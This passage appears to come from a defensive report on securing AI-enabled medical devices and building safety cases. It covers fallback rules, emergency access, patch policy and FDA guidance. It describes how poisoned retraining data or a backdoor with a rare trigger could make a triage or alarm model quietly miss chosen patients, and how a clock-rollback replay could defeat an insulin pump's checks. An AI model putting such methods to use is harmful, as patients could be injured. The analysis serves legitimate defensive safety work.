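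In another experiment, clinical impact was about 25% higher at the same exposure when the most vulnerable technologies were also the most clinically important. But randomly shuffling the technologies' clinical roles made no clear difference on average.

Whether links are one-way or two-way may also matter. Adding 35 one-way links to the segmented design raised exposure by about 4%. A two-way version raised it by 50%, but it also had nearly twice as many links. A pump that sends readings to the patient's record but accepts no commands from it gives an intruder one fewer route.

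Faster isolation looks better in this simulation partly because the model leaves out the harm of disconnecting a device that a patient is using. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which connections staff can block immediately and which they must first discuss with clinicians. In the imaginary hospital, staff can cut the server's internet link at once, because no treatment depends on it. They should cut the server's link to a pump only if the pump can run safely on its own.

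### When stopping is safe

| | Triage tool | Bedside monitor | Infusion controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it stops completely | Scans wait in order of arrival | Staff may miss a dangerous heart rhythm | Blood pressure may collapse within minutes |
| What it must keep doing | Nothing | Measuring, and sounding simple alarms | Delivering the drug at a safe rate |
| What it can stop doing | Everything | Predicting which patients will deteriorate | Adjusting the rate automatically |
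| What staff do instead | Ask doctors which scans are urgent | Check patients more often | Adjust the rate by hand |

The hospital should switch the triage tool off as soon as it suspects tampering. An altered model might move a patient with a brain haemorrhage to the back of the queue, which is worse than having no tool. But if 30 scans are waiting when the tool is switched off and each takes four minutes to read, the last patient waits about two hours, so the hospital may need to call in another radiologist.

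Switching off an AI tool is safe only while people can still do its work. If a hospital has cut its night staff because the tool was reliable, or lets the tool clear scans that nobody else reads, it can no longer switch the tool off safely. A manufacturer can't determine alone whether switching off is safe, because that depends on how each hospital uses the product.

### Fallback rules and manual care

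When the infusion pump loses contact with its controller, the simplest rule is to keep the last rate. That is reasonable after an ordinary network failure but dangerous after an attack, because the intruder may have chosen that rate. Suppose a nurse confirmed 8 ml an hour at 1 a.m., and false readings then made the controller raise the rate to 16. A pump that kept the last rate would continue the overdose.

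Returning to 8 ml avoids this, but it may be too little if the patient has deteriorated since 1 a.m. The pump can't detect whether that has happened, so it should use the confirmed rate only for the few minutes a nurse needs to arrive, measure the pressure with a separate cuff and set the rate by hand. If nurses confirm the rate every hour, the stored value will usually be close to what the patient needs, though this adds to their work.

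An intruder must not be able to access the fallback. The FDA recommends isolating critical functions so that they keep working when an attacker compromises another part of the device. It also recommends that manufacturers specify how well each part can work without communications, including during long disruptions. An attacker might trigger the fallback by jamming the network, so the pump needs the same dose limits in that mode as in normal use.

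Manual care takes more staff than many plans allow for. If 12 patients each need a five-minute check and adjustment every 15 minutes, the ward has four hours of extra work every hour and needs four more nurses. A drill would reveal this shortage before an attack does. It would also show whether nurses who rarely set these rates by hand can still do so, and whether the ward has printed instructions or only copies on the server. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider using their usability tests to check that users can do any security tasks left to them.

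Staff also need to know who can make which decisions about a device. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, and lists three decisions a hospital should assign in advance: overriding a device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. In the example, any nurse should be able to override a pump, and the doctor in charge at night could suspend the controller across the ward without waiting for a manager.

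### Returning to normal service

Erasing the server and reinstalling everything is the quickest way to recover, but it could destroy the evidence of which patients the attack affected, so the hospital should copy the server's storage first. It also has to work out when the intruder got in, because restoring a backup made after that date could let the intruder back in. A valid signature on the model file would not rule out corruption that happened before the file was signed.

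Restoring the software does not help patients who received a wrong result. If the triage tool might have been unsafe for three weeks, the hospital can run those weeks' scans through a clean version and ask a radiologist to reread any whose results differ. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider doing a similar check after ordinary model updates, and to consider whether to tell patients about differences that matter clinically.

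The products can then return in stages. The triage tool could first run in the background, with its results kept out of the queue while staff compare them with radiologists' reports. The controller could at first suggest rates for a nurse to approve, and only later change them itself. These trials would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appeared while they ran, so the hospital also needs the manufacturer to explain how the intruder got in and what the fix changed.

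### When protection harms patients

Suppose the attack has also disabled the hospital's login service, and a nurse needs to increase a patient's noradrenaline. A pump that requires a password it can no longer check would lock out the nurse as well as the intruder. A login that expires during resuscitation causes the same problem without any attack. The FDA recommends automatic logouts only where they suit the setting.

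A common answer is audited emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. The nurse skips the normal login, and the pump records the time and every change, alerts a supervisor and ends the session automatically. Emergency access should let the nurse change the rate within the dose limits, but not change the limits or the software. It also has to work without the network.

An intruder could abuse emergency access too. The FDA recommends requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, for commands that could cause harm if they came from the wrong person. If emergency access requires pressing a button on the pump, someone who breaks in over the internet cannot use it. A malicious visitor at the bedside still could, and the audit would reveal this only afterwards. Audits also become less useful if staff use emergency access 40 times a week, because nobody will investigate each case.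 Such frequent use would suggest the ordinary login is too slow.

A faulty security patch can also injure patients. A hospital that updates all 500 of its pumps at once exposes every patient on a pump to any fault in the patch. Updating a few pumps first limits the damage but may not reveal the fault. If the patch stops one pump in 100, a trial on 50 pumps has about a 40% chance of revealing the fault.

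Returning to the previous software version removes a faulty patch but also reopens the vulnerability that the patch closed. Attackers can exploit this by forcing a device to install older software. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to block downgrades unless one is absolutely necessary for safety, and to record each exception. The manufacturer can sign an authorisation for that downgrade, so that the device accepts it only from the company.

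### Patch timing and old devices

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) divides vulnerabilities by the risk to patients that remains despite existing protections. If that risk is acceptably low, the manufacturer can usually fix the flaw in a routine update without FDA review. If it is unacceptable, the manufacturer should fix the flaw as quickly as possible.

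The FDA gives manufacturers an incentive to fix those serious flaws promptly. It does not intend to enforce one of its reporting rules if the manufacturer warns customers within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60, belongs to a group that shares information about threats, and knows of no related death or serious injury. The 60-day limit is a condition for this leniency rather than a general deadline, and the later law on connected devices requires patches for critical flaws "as soon as possible". Sixty days is also a long time now that AI tools find flaws so quickly.

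A hospital can sometimes protect patients while it waits for a patch. In one FDA example, a manufacturer without a patch tells hospitals to disconnect its device from their network, then releases the patch within 60 days. This works only if the device can function without the network. The guidance adds that an interim protection should not create more risk than the vulnerability. That might allow a hospital to disconnect an infusion pump that a nurse can set by hand, but probably not the only screen that shows every patient's alarms.

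A patch does not protect anyone until hospitals install it. Some pumps may be in constant use, and others may run versions that need a different patch. The FDA wants manufacturers to assess a vulnerability separately for every version in use, including versions of products they no longer sell.

Manufacturers eventually stop issuing patches for a device. The FDA advises them to tell customers in advance when support will end, and to have a process for transferring the risk to customers that includes a warning that the risk can be expected to grow. A hospital usually cannot write its own patch, so it has to isolate the device, replace it or accept the danger. Manufacturers can postpone the end of support by choosing components they can replace if a supplier closes, and by keeping the tools they used to build the original software, without which they may be unable to fix an old pump.

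### Retraining under an approved plan

Manufacturers also update the models themselves, for example to reduce errors or support a new scanner. An important change normally needs a new submission to the FDA, but a manufacturer can avoid this by describing the change in advance, in a predetermined change control plan included in its original submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the current version to 18 August 2025, eight months after the first.

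A plan lists the changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a retrained model fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must keep the old model. Approval does not cover every later change, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance explains when a manufacturer still needs a new submission.

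In one FDA example, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly while sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original.

A model retrained on poisoned data could pass a test that allows a small drop in sensitivity. If the allowed drop is two percentage points, the model could miss two more of every 100 unstable patients, and an attacker could choose which ones. The manufacturer hoped for fewer alarms, so a drop in alarms would not look suspicious. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Without the comparison with the original, ten updates that each lost two points could reduce sensitivity by 20 points.

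In an appendix to its plan guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they prevent poisoning (someone maliciously adding or deleting training data), how they check alarms after an update, and whether they can return to an earlier version. The FDA offers these as questions to consider and notes that not all of them will apply to every product.

The agency's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance is less cautious, because it treats an algorithm change that doesn't affect the software's structure or connections as "unlikely to impact cybersecurity". In a submission for such a change, the FDA mainly asks the manufacturer to report any critical vulnerabilities, update its plan for handling them and supply its software list.

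Retraining on poisoned data fits that description because only the parameters change. The manufacturer could supply an accurate software list and truthfully report that it knew of no critical vulnerability, and the FDA's review of known security concerns would still miss poisoning that nobody had discovered.

The remark makes sense for a conventional program. If engineers change a fixed formula, a reviewer can read the new one, and an intruder gains no new way in. But retraining brings in outside data, and each new batch gives an attacker another chance. A better test would be whether the change uses new data or components. If it does, then whether or not the manufacturer has a change control plan, it should show where they came from and who could alter them.

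Automatic updates need even more care. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software retrains the model without human review, or adapts it to a single hospital. A shift in the incoming data could trigger retraining, so an intruder who altered a hospital's data could both set off the retraining and supply the examples the model learns from.

### Monitoring deployed AI

In November 2026 Schabacker said that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in everyday use. According to Health Data Management, ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI now also accepts reports of AI problems through its existing network for reporting device problems, and has begun to receive them. Both projects concern performance in general, but they could also detect some attacks.

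How much monitoring detects will depend on how the data are combined. Suppose a triage tool reads 1,000 scans a week at one hospital and normally flags 100. That number would typically vary by about nine or ten by chance. If the hospital investigated every week with fewer than 81 flags, it would have roughly one false alarm a year. It would almost certainly notice an attack that hid 40 flags in a week, but it would usually miss one that hid five.

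If 100 such hospitals pooled their results, they would have about 10,000 flags a week, with a typical variation of 95. A corrupted update that hid five flags at every hospital would lower the total by 500, which would be obvious within a week. But an intruder who hid 40 flags at a single hospital would barely change the total. A national monitoring system would therefore need to analyse each hospital's results separately as well as together, and record which version of the model produced them.

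## Arguing that a system is safe when it may be attacked

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Test reports, dose limits and recovery plans each cover one protection, and the safety case explains why they are enough together. It also lets reviewers see which assumptions, if wrong, would make the system unsafe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

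A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the pump never delivers more than its limit in six hours". The evidence might be a record of 10,000 tests. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the tests covered every type of command and used the same software as patients' pumps. If the manufacturer later changes the software, the argument fails even though the test record is still accurate.

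*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) lists military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that require safety cases. In medicine, the FDA has asked makers of infusion pumps to submit them, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

In an imaginary glucose system, a sensor sends signed readings to a phone app, which tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. The main claim of a short safety case for this system is that no single compromised input can cause a dangerous overdose, meaning more insulin in six hours than the limit a clinician has set for the patient. In the threat model, the attacker can record and resend wireless messages and falsify any one input, but cannot change the software.

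| Supporting claim | How it supports the main claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication: the app accepts only recent readings signed by the patient's sensor | Forged readings do not reach the model | Design of the signing system |
| Dose limit: the pump enforces the six-hour limit itself | Any false input that gets through can do only limited harm | Tests of the limit, and clinical reasons for its size |
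| Testing: skilled testers who knew the design could not defeat either protection | The protections work against deliberate attacks as well as accidents | Reports from independent testers |
| Monitoring: the system warns the patient of falling glucose and reports rejected readings to the manufacturer | Someone can step in if a protection fails | Alarm tests and response drills |

The main claim covers only overdoses. A falsely low reading could still make the system withhold insulin that the patient needs, so the manufacturer would have to argue separately that the patient would notice in time.

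### One component that defeats two safeguards

This case relies on an attacker having to defeat both the authentication and the dose limit, but a single attack on the phone's clock might defeat both if they depend on it. For example, the app might use the clock to decide whether a reading is recent, and the pump might copy the time from the phone to add up the insulin it has delivered in the past six hours.

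At 1 a.m. the pump delivers all the insulin its six-hour limit allows. At 3 a.m. an attacker sets the clock back to 3 p.m. the previous day and resends a genuine high reading from that time. The signature is valid and the time matches, so the app accepts the reading. The pump adds up the insulin it delivered between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., which leaves out the 1 a.m. dose. It then delivers more insulin while the 1 a.m. dose is still working.

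The main claim is therefore false. The time is an input, and falsifying it defeats two safeguards at once. The case covered only two inputs, glucose readings and meals. The testers missed the problem because they attacked each protection separately.

A reviewer can look for such flaws by listing everything that each safeguard depends on.

| Dependency | Authentication | Dose limit |
|---|---|---|
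| Time | Phone's clock | Phone's clock |
| Secret | Sensor's signing key | None |
| Software | App and phone's operating system | Pump's software |
| Updates | Manufacturer's server | Manufacturer's server |

The clock is easy to fix. The app can use a nonce (a single-use number) instead of the time to check that a reading is recent. The pump can count the hours with an internal timer that no outside message can change. If the pump restarts and loses count, it should warn the patient and act as if it had just delivered the full limit.

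The table also shows that both safeguards depend on the update server. The main claim can still be true, because the threat model excludes attackers who can change the software. But an intruder who controlled the server might be able to replace both safeguards, so the manufacturer needs a separate argument that this is difficult enough.

Moving the dose limit to the phone would add a third shared dependency, the operating system. The ACM SIGBED blog post *No safety without cyber security* (2020) argues that an operating system must be as trustworthy as the critical programs it keeps apart, because an intruder who controls it can bypass the barriers between them. The post recommends seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof that its code is correct. Even a perfect operating system would not have removed the dependency on the clock, which both safeguards were meant to use.

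### Security-informed safety

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud developed security-informed safety, a method for examining how an attack could affect each claim in an existing safety case. Their example is an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. The table paraphrases some of the changes they propose.

| Claim in the original case | What the security review adds |
|---|---|
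| The delivered device matches the one that passed evaluation | Whether someone could tamper with it in the supply chain |
| Staff have configured the device correctly | Who can change the settings, and who checks them |
| The software has no dangerous flaws | Whether a development tool could insert malicious code or hide a test result |
| The device will cope with future events | Whether it will cope with attackers who become more capable |

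They add a claim that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. This brings confidentiality into the safety case, because stolen design details could make a later attack easier.

The method is practical because the hazards do not change. An overdose was already on the manufacturer's list of hazards, so the team can focus on new causes and on whether the old safeguards are still independent. But Bloomfield and colleagues only outline the method, without results from a finished device, and they expect manufacturers to struggle to show that they have reduced security risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

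The idea has since spread in the UK. The National Protective Security Authority, which advises on protecting critical services, publishes guidance titled *Security Informed Safety*. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional group, explains how to structure a joint argument in its own *Security Informed Safety* (2025).

### What AMLAS and SACE require

The University of York has published two methods for building safety cases. AMLAS covers a machine-learning component, and SACE covers the whole autonomous system around it. Both provide templates for the argument and list the evidence that developers need at each stage.

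*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance of a machine learning component into six stages, from defining what the component must do to checking it inside the finished system. It treats security as a safety requirement for the model only if security affects how dangerous the model's output could be. Protection against forged glucose readings meets that condition because a forged reading can change a dose.

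However, AMLAS defines robustness as coping with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, and its examples are flooded roads and failed sensors. A team could test for such conditions without trying a calculated attack. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a proof covering tiny pixel changes reveals little about how a model will perform in rain. This is a good reason not to rely on such proofs for accidents, but they still matter for security because an attacker may use exactly those changes.

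AMLAS is mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples. Mitra and colleagues list d-Nav, an insulin software product, as using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to such models.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses an insulin pump as one of its examples. Analysts compare the patient's real glucose level, the pump's estimate of it, and the pump's decision. In one dangerous scenario, the patient's glucose rises but the pump does not increase the insulin. SACE treats a wrong estimate as a possible cause of a dangerous scenario, not part of the scenario itself, so a security team can reuse the same list of scenarios and add attacks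 as causes. One of the prompts for finding failures, "erroneous but credible", describes a well-forged reading.

Other parts of SACE need changes to deal with attacks. SACE recommends that a monitor be independent of the component it checks, but it allows both to use the same inputs. A single forged reading could then cause errors in both the model and its monitor, even if different teams designed them.

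SACE also suggests that a pump might be unable to change its insulin rate after losing contact with the hospital's patient records. An attacker could use this fallback to prolong an overdose, so it needs its own dose limit.

### Separate or joint assurance

Specialists disagree about whether security is part of safety, whether the two need separate but linked processes, and whether they should share one assurance case. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can also cover properties such as security.

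The best argument for making security part of safety is that an attacker can make a safety claim false. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* holds that a system is safe only if it is secure enough to perform its safety function. Putting both under one manager also makes someone responsible for deciding whether a login screen that keeps out intruders delays nurses too much. But *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) warns that safety teams tend to oversimplify security. Privacy may also get too little attention if leaks count only when they could cause physical injury.

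Johnson and Kelly favour separate safety and security processes with fixed points for exchanging information. Security threats change faster than most hazards, and a company may issue several patches in the time it takes to repeat a full safety analysis. Security engineers are also too scarce to attend every safety meeting. The FDA's guidance offers another reason for separation, since a product's safety and security risks can differ greatly. A device whose software faults would be very dangerous may be harder to attack than one whose faults would be less dangerous.

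A shared case is the best way to find assumptions that neither team would question alone. In the glucose example, the security team could correctly report that the signatures work, and the safety team that the pump adds up doses as designed. Only someone who read both arguments would see that they rely on the same clock. However, a shared case can become too long for anyone to review properly, and Johnson and Kelly point out that a detailed safety argument could show attackers a system's weaknesses.

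These positions conflict less than they appear to, because one is about what a safety claim must include, another about who does the work, and the third about where the argument is written down. Johnson and Kelly themselves want separate teams to contribute to an integrated case. A manufacturer could follow their approach by keeping the detailed analyses separate, joining them wherever an attack could injure a patient, and restricting access to the sensitive parts.

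Experience with such arrangements is limited. Johnson and Kelly describe expected benefits rather than measured results. The UK government reported in *Cyber Security Advisory* (November 2025) that nobody had yet produced worked examples of how to integrate safety and human factors with its approach to secure design.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Attackers learn and their tools improve, so a safety case can become wrong even if nobody changes the product. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that equipment may not be able to stay in use as long if its protections weaken over time. SACE covers work before a system goes into use and leaves safety management during operation to other methods, so it does not solve this problem.

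Manufacturers can plan when to review each piece of evidence and what to do if it no longer holds. For the glucose system, the plan might look like this.

| Evidence | Reason to review it | Action until the review is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | A year has passed, or a new attack method appears | Rely on the dose limit, if its own evidence is still sound |
| Sensor signatures | Someone leaks a key or breaks the encryption | Ask for finger-prick readings |
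| Tests of the dose limit | The pump's software changes | Keep the old software |
| Clinical reasons for the limit | The patient's need for insulin changes | Have a clinician set a new limit |

Evidence for the dose limit should stay valid longer than the penetration test results. The test shows what particular testers could do with the tools available at the time, while the limit works the same way however skilled the attacker is, as long as they cannot change the pump.

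Repeating the whole analysis each time someone discovers a flaw would be too slow. If a relevant flaw appeared every two weeks and a full review took eight weeks, the case would never be up to date. Johnson and Kelly propose linking each vulnerability to the hazards it could cause, so that a change to one flags the other for review. Tools like the one from Hallajiyan and colleagues can repeat the search for published flaws. BSI (2025), the British standards body, advises reassessing the earlier case whenever a system changes.

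### Claims without a probability of attack

Another objection is that nobody can call a risk acceptable without knowing how likely an attack is. A safety case can partly avoid this problem by assuming that an attack happens and limiting the harm. Let h be the highest probability that an attacker within the threat model could seriously injure a particular patient in a year, and b the probability that someone attacks that patient by other means. Then

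probability of serious injury from an attack ≤ h + b

h is based on the assumption that attackers try the methods in the threat model, so the manufacturer does not need to know how often they do. If the dose limit makes h very small, the risk from these methods is small even if attacks are common.

But b is still unknown, and a manufacturer could make h look better by narrowing the threat model. For example, excluding attacks on the phone's clock would make the original glucose claim true without making any patient safer. Reviewers should therefore examine what the threat model excludes as closely as the evidence for what it includes. Limits on harm that the attacker cannot remove also help with attacks outside the threat model.

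Johnson and Kelly suggest using likelihood to decide how much confidence a claim needs, instead of combining safety and security risks in a single number that hides uncertainty. Some of the work reviewed in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) attaches a confidence level to each claim and adds an argument about the quality of the evidence. The glucose manufacturer might be highly confident in the dose limit but only moderately confident that its testers tried the right attacks. These ratings are still judgements, but a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

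### Paperwork in place of scrutiny

Safety cases can also become a formality. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases* summarises earlier criticisms that they encourage confirmation bias, offer too little guidance on good arguments and deal poorly with uncertainty. A team that has to argue its product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Security cases have similar problems. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) found that published work on them paid little attention to checking their quality.

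Following standards can make this worse if it is the only argument for safety. Bloomfield and colleagues treat compliance as one of three kinds of support, alongside direct evidence of how the system behaves and a search for vulnerabilities. They were also developing software to copy evidence from a compliance questionnaire into the safety case. This could save engineers time, but in the original glucose case, the main claim could be false even if every row contained genuine evidence.

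A manufacturer could counter this bias by paying independent specialists to argue that the system is unsafe, and publishing a summary of the unresolved objections. It could also test its reviewers by putting deliberate flaws into a copy of the case. If they found only four of ten flaws, their approval of the real case would be weak evidence that the system is safe.

### Lessons from road vehicles and aviation

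Carmakers use separate but linked processes for safety and cybersecurity. ISO 26262 deals with injuries from malfunctioning electronics and requires a safety case. ISO/SAE 21434 deals with attacks and requires a separate cybersecurity case. It has engineers rate how feasible an attack is and how it could affect safety, finances, the vehicle's operation and privacy. ISO 26262 requires companies to make sure their safety and security teams communicate.

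The links matter because an attack can bypass a safety function that works perfectly. In guidance on vehicle security, the University of York gives the example of false data reaching the part of an automated vehicle that sets its speed. The vehicle could then hit an obstacle its sensors had correctly detected. An attacker could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction, where stopping is dangerous. Stopping a medical device is similarly dangerous when a patient depends on continuous treatment.

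Aviation links safety and security more closely. DO-326A, an aircraft security standard, covers unauthorised electronic interference that could make an aircraft unsafe. Security engineers rate the consequences using the same severity categories as the aircraft's safety assessment, so both teams mean the same thing by "catastrophic". Support for assurance cases is less consistent. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that NASA researchers considered them the best method for increasingly autonomous systems, while the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them.

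Medical manufacturers could adopt the shared severity scale and the required communication without much difficulty. It would be harder to copy how these industries assign responsibility, since one company usually answers for the design of the whole vehicle or aircraft. Mitra and colleagues describe Twiist, an automated insulin system that combines a Deka pump, Tidepool's dosing algorithm and a FreeStyle Libre sensor. Five of the seven authorised systems they list include parts that the FDA has designated as interoperable, meaning they can work with other companies' products.

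Each company could have a sound safety case for its own part while the combination was unsafe. For example, the pump's maker might assume that the app supplies the correct time, while the app's maker assumes that the pump keeps its own. To prevent this, each case should list what the part guarantees and what it needs from the others, and one named organisation should check that the lists match, repeating the check whenever a company updates its part. Because patients choose their own phones, the combined case should assume as little as possible about the phone, and the pump should enforce the final dose limit.
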